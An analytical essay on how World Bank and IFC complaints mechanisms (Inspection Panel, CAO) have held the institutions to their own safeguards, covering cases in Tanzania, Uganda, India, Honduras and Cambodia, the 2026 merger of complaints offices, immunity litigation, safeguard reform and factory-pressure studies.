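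In September 2024 the Panel found that Bank management had not recognised that stronger park management would restrict people's access to the park, and so had not addressed the harm to their livelihoods. The Oakland Institute's response, which Witness Radio reposted as *World Bank Fails to Remedy Harms it Caused in Tanzania*, quotes the Panel on "critical failures" and "serious harm". The World Bank (2025) wrote in a factsheet that the relevant safeguards "were not applied in a proper and timely manner". Zawya's *World Bank to spend $112mln to fix flaws in wound-up Tanzania project* noted that the report criticised the Bank more than the Tanzanian authorities, but the Panel has no mandate to judge a government.

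Tanzania cancelled the project on 6 November, seven weeks after the report, much as India and China had earlier given up their loans. The cancellation meant that project funds could no longer pay for any remedy.

### What the residents of Ruaha received

The board approved an action plan in April 2025. In February 2026 management reported that it and the government had completed every action in the plan. For the two main actions, "completed" meant that the Bank had approved two new projects.

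One is a $2.8 million grant for 45 villages, including the five inside the park. It pays for small business grants, boreholes, cattle troughs and other works, and comes to about $62,000 a village. By October 2025 the Bank had paid 41 per cent of it to the water authority that runs the project. An organisation hired that month to provide legal information and counselling had not yet begun fieldwork because of restrictions during the election. The other is a $100 million programme that covers 65 districts across Tanzania and does not operate inside protected areas. It accounts for most of the $112 million in Zawya's headline, so very little of that sum is specifically for the people whose complaint led to it.

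The government also expanded its complaints system, which recorded 73 complaints in September and October 2024. The Bank's country office added a hotline, and by November 2025 the office had received three complaints about the government's dealings with settlements around the park. The office shared these complaints with the government, which may discourage people who fear reprisals from complaining.

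None of this compensates people for lost land or cattle. In October 2025, one of the complainants and other residents spoke to management by video with their cameras off and said the plan did not address their demands. Management considered claims over the 2008 expansion to be outside the Bank's remit. The Oakland Institute (2025) accuses the government and the Bank of violating the plan, and accuses rangers of killing two villagers in the park.

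The promise not to resettle anyone also looks less secure. In September 2025, according to local media, Tanzania's president told an election rally that the five villages would have to move. The government then assured the Bank in writing that its position had not changed, and by February 2026 the Bank knew of no steps towards resettlement. But the Bank said that because the project had closed, it no longer had a legal basis to require the government to follow Bank policies if the government changed its mind.

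### Why the Bank acted, and what it could still do

| | Uganda | Tanzania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First complaint to the Panel | December 2014 | June 2023 |
| Bank suspends payments | October 2015 | April 2024 |
| Who ended the project | The Bank, December 2015 | The government, November 2024 |
| Panel's report | August 2016 | September 2024 |
| Other lending | Bank suspended other road works, then withheld new loans | Bank approved a new $100 million programme in June 2025 |
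| What residents received | Payment for land; clubs, counselling and training for girls | A halt to resettlement; a share of a $2.8 million grant |

The kind of harm seems to have mattered a great deal in Uganda. Bank staff had been finding breaches over land and construction damage since 2013 without suspending the project. In 2014 the roads authority lifted a partial suspension of the contractor's work without meeting the conditions, and the Bank let that pass. It stopped paying only after the allegations about girls. Berger thinks these horrified senior managers, partly because the Bank saw itself as a champion of women and girls. Residents who had kept asking about land compensation also benefited, because the Bank made those payments a condition for resuming other work.

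Serious harm does not always produce as strong a response as it did in Uganda. The allegations in Tanzania included violence by rangers, and the wider changes that followed were guidance and training for staff on protected areas. The Bank could not easily distance itself from men building a road in Uganda with its money, whereas in Ruaha it could point out that the government had moved the boundary years before the project.

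The influence of the press is harder to judge. The international reports that Berger cites appeared on the day Kim announced the cancellation and in the following month, so they aren't evidence that publicity caused it, though they may have contributed to the later reforms. The timing is better evidence of the Panel's influence, since the Bank moved to stop payments on the day the Panel registered the second complaint. Berger also credits the United States, whose officials pressed management on details such as staffing and services for the girls, and doubts that there would have been much internal reform without them. That agrees with Buntaine's findings on powerful member states, although Berger's organisation had lobbied those officials and has an interest in believing that the lobbying worked.

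Money probably made it easier for the Bank to cancel the Ugandan project. The project was far behind schedule and close to its end, so the Bank gave up little. Uganda still wanted the other road projects and new loans, and had to meet conditions to get them. Tanzania's government had a similar reason to comply between April and November 2024, when payments were suspended but could still resume. After the Bank cancelled the credit, it had only the government's written assurances and the new projects, which the Bank had designed to support livelihoods, not to settle old claims.

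The two cases also differed legally. In Uganda, the financing agreement required the government to finish paying for land even after the project closed, and there was a list of people to pay. In Ruaha, the project had never treated the villagers' losses as requiring compensation, so when it closed there was no such list and no debt to enforce.

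## The IFC: findings that management could reject

In Uganda and Tanzania, the World Bank could put pressure on governments that still wanted its money. The IFC, the World Bank Group's main private-sector arm, lends to companies, and its influence over a company can end once the company repays its loan. People harmed by a project the IFC finances can complain to the CAO, which can find that the IFC broke its own rules but cannot order it to act.

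### What happens to a CAO finding

The CAO's requirements for a complaint are easy to meet. As Ta and Graham explain, a complaint has to concern a project of the IFC or of MIGA, the World Bank Group's insurance arm. It must raise a social or environmental issue and come from someone who believes the issue affects them. The complainant doesn't have to say which rule the IFC broke. If the parties don't want mediation or can't agree, CAO staff decide whether the case merits an investigation. They investigate how well the IFC checked on its client, so the formal finding is about the IFC, not the client.

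The IFC's management then replies, usually with an action plan, and the CAO monitors what follows. The CAO can keep a case open for years and report publicly that the problem remains, but it has no stronger penalty.

In 2013 the CAO reported to the president of the World Bank Group, who was also responsible for the IFC. It now reports directly to the boards of the IFC and MIGA.

### The coal plant at Mundra

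In 2008 the IFC lent $450 million to Coastal Gujarat Power, a subsidiary of the Indian company Tata Power, for a 4,150-megawatt coal plant near the port of Mundra. The plant cost about $4.14 billion, and the IFC put it in Category A. It takes in seawater for cooling and returns it warm to the Gulf of Kutch. Families of Wagher Muslims, a minority community, live for eight or nine months of the year at two fishing harbours on the same stretch of coast.

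The fishers' association complained to the CAO in June 2011 that the plant had displaced people, damaged the fishing and polluted the air. A mediation team visited twice before the complainants asked for an investigation instead. When the investigators arrived in February 2013, the plant was already running at about 80 per cent of capacity.

The audit, CAO (2013), found that nobody had collected basic data on the families who lived at the harbours seasonally. The IFC therefore could not have applied its displacement rule properly, although there were signs that the plant had displaced some of these families. The IFC had also not ensured that the cooling system would meet its guidelines, even though projections showed warm water spreading for kilometres into the shallow gulf. The local air was polluted enough to trigger a World Bank guideline against any net increase in soot and sulphur dioxide,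 but the IFC had not applied it. The IFC had also paid too little attention to the combined effect of the plant and a slightly larger coal plant being built about two kilometres away.

The CAO credited IFC staff with making at least nine supervision visits and with using their influence early on to get the plant to meet the general emissions guidelines. But they trusted the company and thought the project was going well, so they did not treat the fishers' complaints as possible breaches.

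The IFC disputed much of this in September 2013. *IFC erred in funding Tata Mundra power project* (Chakravartty, 2013) reports that two IFC directors replied that the fishing settlements were temporary, that only part of the sandbars had gone, and that catches had begun to fall in 2007, before construction. The World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, endorsed the reply. The IFC did publish an action plan in November. In *Statement by Jin-Yong Cai regarding CAO Audit of Tata Mundra* (Cai, 2013), the IFC's chief executive wrote that management had "taken on board many of the suggestions", although on those points the audit had found breaches rather than made suggestions.

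Most of the plan consisted of further studies, and the company would decide on remedies once it had the results. In January 2015 the CAO judged this insufficient and called for quick remedial action. The IFC replied, more than a year after the audit, that the studies would clarify "whether and how" it was addressing the findings (Sheahan and Landy, 2015, *IFC Response to CGPL CAO Monitoring Report*). The CAO reached the same conclusion in 2017, and in September 2018 the company repaid its loan early. The IFC took no further action.

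CAO's *Third Monitoring Report* (2025) found no evidence that the company's survey of 21 villages recorded how the plant had affected the seasonal fishers. A livelihood plan covered 24 people who fish on foot. The company had promised to study the combined effects of local industry as part of expanding the plant, but it never expanded the plant, and CAO found no sign of the study. The company did upgrade its coal conveyor and install sprinklers to keep dust down, though particle pollution still exceeded the standard at some sites.

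India's government did not let the CAO visit in 2017 or 2018. When CAO staff returned in March 2025, residents told them of smaller catches, eroding shores, salty drinking water and breathing problems. The CAO thought most of this probably came from the whole industrial zone, but attributed several effects at least partly to the plant, including erosion near the outfall and the death of young fish in the cooling intake. It recommended a cooling system that reuses its water and a programme to protect the coast. It also closed the case, because the IFC no longer had any business with the company.

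The company carried out most of the promised studies with the IFC's encouragement, but this made little difference to the fishers. Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, law professors who helped set up the Inspection Panel, therefore slightly overstate the case when they write in Global Issues that the IFC ignored the finding. On the five levels of change, the audit altered the public reply and produced some dust control, but the CAO could not establish that the plan had achieved its aims.

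The Asian Development Bank had also financed the plant, and its complaints office found similar breaches. The bank's board approved remedial actions and had the office monitor them. By 2018 the office reported some progress but significant gaps, particularly in the fishers' access to their fishing grounds. A more cooperative board seems to have helped somewhat, but it could not undo the effects of a plant already running.

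### When the board objected

A few months after the Mundra audit, the CAO published a critical audit of the IFC's loan to Dinant, a palm-oil company in Honduras. The IFC had agreed to lend $30 million and had paid out half of it. Dozens of people had died in a conflict over land around the company's plantations. Farmers' groups accused Dinant's security guards of some of the killings, which the company denied. The IFC's first reply to the audit, in January 2014, was weak. More than seventy civil-society groups protested and the board criticised the reply. The IFC then produced a stronger plan.

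The CAO's powers and the World Bank's president were the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference. The harm alleged in Honduras was much more shocking, and the IFC would have found it hard to answer allegations of killings with an offer of more studies. The IFC also still had half the Dinant loan to withhold, whereas the Mundra plant had reached full capacity before the audit came out. India's government had chosen the site, technology and fuel for Mundra, which made changes to the plant a matter of national energy policy. The board also refused to accept management's first answer in the Dinant case.

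The board probably had the most influence on the reply itself, because something similar had happened the year before. In 2013 the CAO audited the IFC's lending through banks and funds. According to a letter from civil-society groups (Accountability Counsel, 2013), the IFC developed an action plan only when the board's Committee on Development Effectiveness intervened. The IFC later reported that it had begun to disclose every project its private equity funds invested in, which was more than its rules required (IFC, 2015). The Dinant case is good evidence that pressure changed what the IFC committed to do, but much weaker evidence about whether people in Honduras became safer.

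### Cambodia: the board takes management's side

In 2022 two Cambodian organisations filed a complaint on behalf of 18 people who had borrowed from microfinance firms, which make small loans to people without access to ordinary banks. The IFC had put more than $400 million into such firms in Cambodia. The CAO investigated six of the firms and concluded that the IFC had neither vetted nor supervised them as its sustainability policy required. Borrowers had come under pressure to sell farmland, take children out of school or borrow more to keep up their payments. One family interviewed for *World Bank rejects its own watchdog's findings* (The World, 2026) earned about $750 a year and had borrowed some $37,000 from four lenders, all funded by the IFC.

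IFC management said it had taken significant action against aggressive lending, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report* (2026). But it also said that the policies the CAO cited did not apply to microfinance and that the whole investigation was outside the CAO's remit. Management had tried to stop the investigation on similar grounds in 2023 and then backed down.

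On 23 June 2026 the board sided with management, stating that there was "no policy noncompliance" (IFC, 2026). It still approved a plan for the 18 complainants, under which the IFC would hire someone to help them renegotiate their loans and use Cambodia's existing complaint services. Two days later, the CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, announced her resignation and linked it to the board's decision (Ferretti, 2026, *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*).

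The World describes this as the first time that the IFC had rejected its watchdog's findings, though IFC management had disputed much of the Mundra audit 13 years earlier, with the president's approval. What was new was that the board itself declared that there had been no breach. The board also instructed the office to suspend its other cases about the treatment of microfinance borrowers and take no new ones for the time being (CAO, 2026). ICIJ counted ten such cases in Cambodia and one in Rwanda.

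Management's argument about the rules had some merit. The IFC wrote its sustainability policy largely with physical projects in mind, and reasonable people could disagree about how far it covers a bank's treatment of its borrowers. But the board also decided to consider, when it next updates the policy, whether it should cover consumer protection at all. If that question was open, the board had a weak basis for declaring so firmly that nobody had broken the existing policy.

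Over 100 organisations and experts protested, according to Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability System* (2026). That is more than had protested over Dinant, but this time the board sided with management, and it has not reversed its decision. The two cases fit Buntaine's finding that complaints work when powerful member governments take them up. They also show that a board can side with either management or the complaints office. The board does not always protect management. On 10 July, two weeks after the Cambodia statement, CAO announced that the board had approved an IFC action plan in response to an investigation of the Karot hydropower project in Pakistan.

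By November only two of the Cambodian families had accepted the IFC's help. Others told The World that they no longer trusted the IFC to be fair. The head of one of the organisations that filed the complaint had faced a criminal charge of incitement during the investigation.

The IFC also has a policy on remedy, called the remedial action framework. In February 2023, campaigners were asking the IFC to strengthen an early version. Berry (2026) writes in *Accountability Under Review* that the framework applies to the World Bank Group's private-sector projects but not to its loans to governments, and that some people hope a merged complaints office would extend it to both. Regardless of the framework, other borrowers cannot treat the help for the 18 borrowers as a precedent, because the board approved it "on an exceptional basis".

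### One complaints office instead of three

On 8 June 2026, two weeks before the Cambodia decision, the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge the CAO with the Inspection Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service, which mediates complaints about loans to governments. The official reasons are to reduce fragmentation and simplify the process for complainants (World Bank 2026). The merger is also part of an effort by the Group's president, Ajay Banga, to make its separate arms work more as one institution. The new office will investigate, mediate and advise, and its head will report to the boards rather than to management. The boards promised "non-regression", meaning the new rules should be no weaker than the old ones.

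Critics objected that the boards had approved the merger before anyone had written those rules. In Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), Dustin Schäfer of the German campaign group Urgewald complains that the boards released their task force's final report only after voting, so outsiders could not see what had changed since the draft. More than 50 groups asked to help choose the new head, as the CAO's policy had long allowed. Bradlow and Hunter had proposed two offices, one for investigations and one for mediation. They wanted three people to lead the investigations, because three can resist pressure from management better than one.

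The Bank Information Center, which helped bring the Uganda road case, supports the merger on conditions. In a guest opinion for Devex, *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability*, the Center argues that campaigners cannot go on defending a system that routinely fails to deliver remedy. It wants the new office to be able to open investigations without a complaint, recommend remedies and monitor them closely. These would be real improvements, but the office still could not order a remedy, and the board could still reject its findings.

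In June the boards said that the merger would affect no active or pending cases. Within a month, the IFC's board suspended the microfinance cases. This decision was separate from the merger, but the result for the complainants was the same. In August the boards began recruiting a head for the merged office, according to CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026). Until they appoint one, the Inspection Panel's chair, Ibrahim Pam, is also running the CAO.

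### Would courts supply the missing penalty?

*Glass Half Full?* concluded in 2016 that development banks had proved unwilling or unable to do their part in the system. It called for complaints offices to have binding powers and for banks to stop claiming immunity in national courts. The Mundra fishers had already begun to challenge that immunity in court.

In 2015 several residents of Gujarat, a local government body and the fishers' association sued the IFC in Washington. According to Jones Day's *D.C. Circuit Holds International Finance Corporation Immune From Suit* (2021), they argued that the IFC had negligently failed to make the company follow the environmental standards that were conditions of the loan. Precedent at the time gave international organisations absolute immunity from such suits in Washington's federal courts, and two courts ruled for the IFC.

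The Supreme Court overturned that precedent in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* on 27 February 2019, by seven votes to one (Eliot Kim, *The Supreme Court Rules in Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, 2019). It held that international organisations have no more immunity than foreign governments. People can sue foreign governments in the United States over their commercial activities, so the fishers' case could go ahead if it met the conditions of that exception.

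The fishers' suit did not fall within the exception they relied on, which covers only a suit "based upon" commercial activity in the United States. Courts decide this by looking for the gravamen, meaning the conduct that injured the plaintiffs. In an earlier case, a Californian had bought a rail pass in the United States and lost her legs under a train in Austria, and the Supreme Court held that her suit was based on what happened in Austria. The fishers argued that the IFC had made the important decisions at its headquarters in Washington. The district court dismissed the case in February 2020, and the appeals court agreed in July 2021 that the gravamen was "injurious activity that occurred in India" (D.C. Circuit, 2021). In April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time.

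The fishers therefore won a change in American law but no compensation, and no court decided whether the IFC had been negligent. The 2019 ruling may help an unpaid contractor in Washington more than people who live beside a project. Most development projects cause damage in the country where they are built, usually through a company's actions rather than the lender's, so the same reasoning would defeat most suits like this one. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Immunity of International Organizations* points out that an organisation's founding treaty may also give it wider immunity than the ruling allows.

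Winning on immunity would only have got the fishers a trial. They would then have had to prove that this plant, and not the port or the other power station, had ruined their catch, and the CAO itself attributed most of the complaints to the area's combined development. An investigator can find that the IFC failed to gather data without proving what caused the losses, but a court usually needs proof of the cause as well before it awards damages.

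Legal liability might also make institutions write weaker rules. The fishers' claim was based on standards that the IFC had made conditions of its loan. If each broken condition could cost the IFC millions of dollars, its lawyers would have reason to want fewer conditions and vaguer wording, and staff might put less in writing. Later complainants, including those who never sue, would then have less to cite.

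The lawsuit provides some evidence that liability discourages openness. The CAO had finished its third report on Mundra in early 2019 but held it back until September 2025, at first because the case was in court, though the litigation can't explain the last three years of the delay. The Centre for Financial Accountability (2025), an Indian organisation, accuses the CAO of concealing crucial evidence from the Supreme Court. The report probably wouldn't have changed the result, since the courts ruled on immunity and not on whether the IFC had fixed anything. But it might have helped the fishers put public pressure on the IFC.

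There is less evidence that liability weakens the rules themselves. The CAO found that the environmental commitments at Mundra were hard to monitor, and the IFC had accepted that wording when it still had absolute immunity. In Cambodia the board chose a narrow reading of the policy five years after the appeals court had made a successful suit unlikely. So institutions have reasons to prefer loose rules even without a threat from the courts. The argument also depends on a strict rule being worth keeping even if nobody enforces it. The guideline on polluted air was strict but did little for the people living near the plant, who might have been better off with a more modest limit that a judge could enforce.

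Some campaigners now use the board's conduct to argue for more liability. In a joint statement, civil-society groups wrote that the CAO "can no longer credibly shield IFC from legal liability" (Both ENDS, 2026). This argument may persuade a legislature to narrow the immunity of organisations like the IFC. It is less likely to persuade an American court under present law, because the fishers' case depended on where the injury happened, not on whether they had a trustworthy complaints office.

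## The World Bank rewrites the rules it was held to

In the Cambodian case, the IFC's board avoided a finding by reading its policy narrowly. An institution can also change a standard it wrote. The World Bank has done so twice since its board created the Inspection Panel, and both times critics accused it of making complaints harder to win.

### The charge of "Panel-proofing"

At the start of the 1990s the Bank kept most of its safeguard policies in operational directives, long documents that mixed orders to staff with background and advice. Over the next decade it converted them into operational policies and bank procedures, which staff had to follow, and good practices, which were only advice. It converted its rules on environmental assessment in 1999 and on resettlement at the end of 2001.

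The division matters to complainants because the Panel can enforce only the binding parts. The Panel's governing resolution (World Bank, 2020) excludes "guidance notes, good practice notes and similar documents". Campaigners accused the Bank of "Panel-proofing" its policies by softening awkward requirements or moving them into the advisory part so that nobody could base a complaint on them.

The Bank said it adopted the new format because the directives had left staff unsure which sentences they had to obey. In its Qinghai report, the Panel found staff divided over whether the policies were binding at all, which gives this explanation some support. The new format also existed before the Panel did, so fear of complaints cannot have been the only reason for it. That fear may still have influenced what staff put in each part. Motive is hard to prove either way, but any requirement that became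 a good practice was outside the Panel's remit.

### The second rewriting

In 2012 the Bank began a review of all its safeguard policies. Its president, Jim Yong Kim, said it had "no intention of diluting the safeguards". This gave campaigners another published promise to hold the Bank to, and Bugalski notes in *The Demise of Accountability at the World Bank?* that they used it in their lobbying.

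They soon thought the Bank was breaking it. Devex's *No easy path for the World Bank's safeguards* describes a consultation at which campaigners read out a statement rejecting the current draft, and representatives of two dozen groups then walked out. They told the Bank's officials that the safeguards "are not yours to throw away". History gives that claim some support. Hunter (2020), in *Contextual Accountability, the World Bank Inspection Panel*, recalls that the Bank strengthened its policies in the early 1990s after activists had worked through legislators in donor countries. The board, however, was still free to adopt any text it chose.

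The last round of consultations covered 33 countries, 30 of them borrowers. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Review and update of the World Bank’s environmental and social safeguard policies* (2016), the round focused on whether the new rules were workable. The board approved the Environmental and Social Framework on 4 August 2016. It applies to investment projects that the Bank began preparing from October 2018 onward. Earlier projects remain under the older rules.

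The framework separates the Bank's duties from the borrower's, which the old policies had mixed together, into one policy for the Bank and ten standards for the borrower. Like the old safeguards, the framework excludes some kinds of loan, such as general support for a government's budget. The excluded kinds made up about a third of the Bank's commitments between 2009 and 2012.

### The Bank's reasons

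The Bank's strongest argument for the new rules is that they cover more. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Implementing the World Bank’s Environmental and Social Framework* (2024), a plan by the Bank's own evaluators for assessing the reform, lists working conditions, community health and safety, and non-discrimination among the additions. The framework also covers disability. Under the old policies, a labourer on a Bank-financed road could not cite a safeguard on working conditions. Even Bugalski, who opposed the reform, thought the draft resettlement standard was better than the old policy in some respects. The draft prohibited forced evictions and required arrangements for squatters to get adequate housing that nobody could easily take from them.

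The Bank also wanted to match its effort to the risk. Much of its attention had gone to projects before approval, and it now planned to give the riskiest ones more staff and money throughout their lives. Critics of detailed rules had long complained that staff cared more about completing each step than about what happened to people. The resettlement record partly supports that complaint, since decades of detailed rules had not even produced reliable figures on displacement.

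Another reason was competition from new development banks set up by China and other emerging economies, which many people expected to impose fewer conditions. Priester (2020), in *Safeguard Reforms at the World Bank*, accepts that the Bank had strong reasons to become more flexible but fears a race to the bottom. The concern about competition was reasonable, given the evidence that some borrowers do avoid safeguards. It supports making the rules cheaper and faster to follow, but not necessarily making them vaguer.

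### What a complainant could prove

The table compares the old and new wording of two requirements. The new resettlement wording comes from the July 2015 draft, and the rest comes from texts the Bank adopted.

| | Resettlement | Environmental assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old wording | "As a condition of appraisal", the borrower provides a draft plan "which conforms to this policy" | Bank staff ensure that the borrower "selects and engages independent, recognized experts or firms" |
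| What would prove a breach | The Bank appraised the project without a plan, or with one that fell short of the policy | The borrower hired nobody, or hired people who were not independent |
| New wording | The project must meet the standards "in a manner and within a timeframe acceptable to the Bank" | The Bank's own checks must be "proportionate to the nature and potential significance" of the risks |
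| What would prove a breach | The Bank accepted an unreasonable timetable, or people had to move before a step that should have come first | The Bank checked less than the known risks called for |

Under the old resettlement policy, a family in the path of a dam could show a breach before anyone demolished a house, while the Bank could still refuse the loan. The family needed only the date of the appraisal and a copy of the resettlement plan, or evidence that there was none. However, if nobody could yet tell whom a project would displace, the borrower could submit general principles first and a full plan later. The borrower also had to make the draft plan available locally, in a language that the people facing displacement could understand. Of 15 complaints between 2001 and 2013 that alleged a breach of this policy, 12 included poor access to information and consultation.

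In the new system, the Bank and the borrower agree on a commitment plan, which becomes part of the loan contract and sets out what the borrower will do and by when. The borrower can promise a full resettlement plan for later, so the lack of one at approval is no longer a breach in itself. The family can still win if evictions begin too early, because the draft policy required the Bank to prohibit harmful work until the relevant plans were complete, but demolition may have started by then. The family can also argue that the Bank should never have accepted the timetable, but the text leaves that judgement largely to the Bank.

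On environmental assessment, complainants could once check who had done the early survey and whom they worked for. This duty was narrow but easy to verify. Under the new policy, they have to establish how serious the risk looked at the time and persuade the Panel that the Bank's checks were too light for it. Priester points out that the Bank does not have to seek a third party's opinion or contact affected people itself. Rayyan Hassan of the NGO Forum on ADB, a network that monitors the Asian Development Bank, objected that the World Bank had also dropped a requirement of 120 days for public comment. Complainants could have proved a breach of that requirement by counting the days.

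Much of the debate was about the change from "ensure" to "require". The old policies often told staff to "ensure" that the borrower did something, and the new framework mostly tells them to "require" it. Human Rights Watch and the Panel both saw a possible problem, because an official could require an assessment and file it without checking its quality. The verb probably matters less than the loss of specific duties with dates attached. IILJ's *Empowering the Inspection Panel*, a report by a law clinic at New York University, points out that the old policies also used "requires" in places, including on the inspection of dams. In 2024 the Bank's evaluators still described the Bank as responsible for ensuring that projects complied.

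The clinic studied the 2015 draft and concluded that the Panel could still hold the Bank to account. It reasoned that investigators can judge whether the Bank met a general duty to check projects properly. The Bigodi road case supports this, since the Panel found a violation there although the old policy did not explicitly mention sexual exploitation. A list of specific duties might not have covered it.

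Bugalski thought the vague requirements gave complainants few "hooks" for a case. The clinic's position is closer to this than it looks. It expected managers and directors to argue that a Bank with less control over projects should bear less responsibility for them, and it advised the Panel to assert its powers in its first cases under the new rules. A general duty can be enforceable, but complainants then depend much more on the Panel reading it broadly and the board allowing an investigation.

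### Promises for later and borrowers' own rules

The Bank described the change in timing as "less front-loading during project preparation", with more supervision afterwards to make up for it. But Bugalski found that the draft said little about monitoring except that it should be proportionate to the risk, whereas the old resettlement policy had set out detailed supervision duties from the start of a project to its completion. The Bank also has less influence once it has approved a loan, because it rarely suspends payments.

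An earlier Panel case shows the danger of postponing safeguards. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the assessment of a Bank project on logging concessions left out the Pygmy people who lived in the forest. It also missed the value of firewood, game and medicinal plants, which was more than ten times the expected revenue from logging. The Panel warned that a safeguard postponed at the design stage "may become an unapplied measure". The old rules, which imposed strict duties before approval, had not prevented this failure, but they had allowed the Panel to identify it clearly.

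The framework also relies more on borrowers' own laws in place of the Bank's standards. A pilot programme from 2005 had allowed this only where a country's rules were equivalent to principles drawn from the safeguards, or where the borrower filled the gaps. Under the 2015 draft, the project had only to achieve objectives "materially consistent" with the standards. Borrowers must also be able to enforce their laws. In 2010 the Asian Development Bank judged Vietnam's framework to be 62 per cent equivalent to its own safeguards, but found little local capacity to apply it.

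The draft procedure provided for filling gaps in national systems only project by project. This gives up much of the advantage of working through those systems, which is that better laws would protect people on every project in the country, including those the Bank does not finance. Relying on national systems can also weaken the response to a complaint. After the Panel criticised a project with the South African power company Eskom, the Bank's managers declined in 2012 to draw up a plan to fix the problems, saying that South Africa's regulators were already dealing with them.

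As in the earlier dispute over Panel-proofing, the Bank put some matters in guidance, including its thresholds for greenhouse gas emissions. The Bank adopted the framework a few months after cancelling the Ugandan road, yet the framework does not explicitly mention sexual exploitation. A good practice note covers the subject, and the Panel's resolution excludes such notes. Contractors now have separate obligations, and another group of girls could still base a complaint on the general standard for community health and safety. But they could not rely on the note, which gives the most detailed advice on preventing the abuse.

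### What the record shows so far

The Bank said it would concentrate on "outcomes rather than procedural compliance" and asked outsiders to judge it by results. Eight years after the board approved the framework, it was still hard to tell whether outcomes had improved. By July 2024 the framework covered 1,546 projects, 593 of which had been running for more than three years. Yet the evaluators had to start by building a database, because the Bank's own data were not in a usable form. They also noted that the Bank had made less progress on their 2010 recommendation to include measures of environmental and social results in its projects. These gaps do not mean that people fared worse under the new rules.

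Complaints take years to reach the Panel, so investigations provide little evidence either. The inquiry into Ruaha National Park concerned a project the Bank approved before the framework took effect. Two later complaints, from Central Asia and Uganda, fall under the new rules.

In the first, people living downstream of Tajikistan's Rogun dam complained that it would reduce and pollute the water reaching Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. They said the assessment relied on old data, nobody had consulted them, and the commitment plan was inadequate. The Inspection Panel's *Sustainable Financing for Rogun Hydropower Project* records that the Panel visited Tajikistan and recommended an investigation in June 2025. In November the board ruled the complaint ineligible without judging its merits, and the Panel closed the case.

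According to The Times of Central Asia, the board's reason was that only citizens of the borrowing country can ask for an investigation, although the Bank had accepted similar complaints from Uzbekistan about the same dam in 2010. The complaint therefore failed because of a restriction on who can complain, which dates from the Panel's founding in 1993, rather than because of vague wording. The board could have avoided this restriction by ordering the investigation itself, as it did over Qinghai.

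The Ugandan complaint, about a $148 million project to manage forests and national parks, has gone further. It comes from the Batwa, a people whom the authorities evicted from their forests in the 1990s. Two Batwa representatives said in August 2025 that the project excluded their communities from decisions and benefits, and that they had faced threats. The Bank's managers replied that most of the harm long predated the project. They pointed to agreements that let local groups use forest resources, to training and supplies for 230 Batwa, and to 14 water tanks.

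The Panel accepted that it could not examine compensation for the original evictions. But in its *Report and Recommendation on a Request for Inspection* (2026), it doubted whether the access agreements protected the Batwa's rights to the forest and recommended an investigation. The board agreed about two weeks later. The clinic's fear that directors would resist such cases has not come true here.

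The project's history also shows a weakness of proportionality, the rule that ties scrutiny to risk. The Bank rated the project's environmental and social risk as moderate when it approved the project in 2020. It raised the rating to substantial in April 2025 and to high that June, two months before the complaint. If the first rating was too low, the rule would have allowed the Bank to check too little for five years. The record does not yet show whether the Bank did check too little, and the Bank could fairly say that the system was adjusting to new information, as intended.

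The Inspection Panel's *Investigation Plan* (2026) takes the approach the New York clinic recommended. The Panel intends to examine whether the Bank's supervision was adequate, whether benefits were sufficiently directed at the Batwa, and whether their participation was effective. These are all matters of judgement, and the Panel is treating them as enforceable. The case may also help to show how much difference the framework's wider coverage makes. The Batwa invoke the framework's requirement for free, prior and informed consent, which the evaluators list among the additions. However, one of the Panel's questions refers to "consultations", which would be a weaker requirement. The Panel hoped to finish within six months of publishing its plan in April 2026, but it appears to have released no findings by early December.

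## Factories under pressure: two studies with comparison groups

Factories often face rules that are easier to check than those the Batwa are relying on, because anyone with the data can compare a wage or a chimney's emissions with the number the rule sets. There are also thousands of factories, so researchers can compare those that came under pressure with similar ones that did not. Nobody could do this for a single dam or national park.

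Two articles in the *American Economic Review* compared factories under pressure with other factories. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) studied Indonesian factories during the 1990s campaigns against brands such as Nike. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which volunteers in China reported factories that broke pollution limits. Both found that pressure changed what factories did. But the state set the pollution limits in China and the minimum wage in Indonesia, so neither study directly tests whether pressure holds institutions to standards they wrote themselves.

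### The campaign against Nike

Nike, Reebok and Adidas bought shoes and clothes from contractors in Indonesia. Jeff Ballinger, an American who had studied Nike's workers there, published an article about them in *Harper's* in 1992. Television and other magazines took up the story, and press coverage of Indonesian sweatshops grew from almost nothing in 1990 to a peak in 1996.

According to *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), the campaigns forced large footwear companies to raise wages, improve conditions and sign codes of conduct. A code of conduct is a company's published set of rules for how its suppliers must treat their workers. The brand usually writes the code itself but, unlike with most self-written standards, the supplier bears much of the cost.

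The codes were therefore partly a result of the campaigns, and it is unclear how much campaigners used them as the standard. The clearest numeric rule was Indonesia's legal minimum wage, and compliance with it was the main demand in a growing number of strikes.

The government hardly enforced that wage, and in the mid-1990s the fine for underpaying was about $50. In Harrison and Scorse's simple model, a factory breaks the law if it expects to save more than the penalty will cost. Suppose a factory saves $10,000 a year by underpaying, and has to pay the full wage plus $50 if caught. Underpaying is worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught is above 99.5 per cent. A campaign against a foreign brand raises that chance, and adds a much larger penalty if the brand might take its orders elsewhere.

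### What happened to wages

Harrison and Scorse used the Indonesian government's annual survey of manufacturers, which is compulsory for firms with more than 20 employees. They compared 1990 with 1996 and stopped there because the financial crisis of 1997 would have swamped any effect of the campaigns. Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, give average yearly wages for production workers in 1996 dollars:

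| Type of factory | Textiles, clothing and footwear, 1990 | 1996 | Other industries, 1990 | 1996 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exporting | $623 | $886 | $824 | $905 |
| Foreign-owned | $756 | $967 | $1,517 | $1,618 |
| Domestic | $459 | $613 | $483 | $661 |

Exporters in the industries that campaigners targeted raised wages by $263, compared with $81 at other exporters. The gap was similar among foreign-owned factories, but statistically uncertain. There was no such gap among domestic factories, which makes sense if the pressure came through foreign brands and customers.

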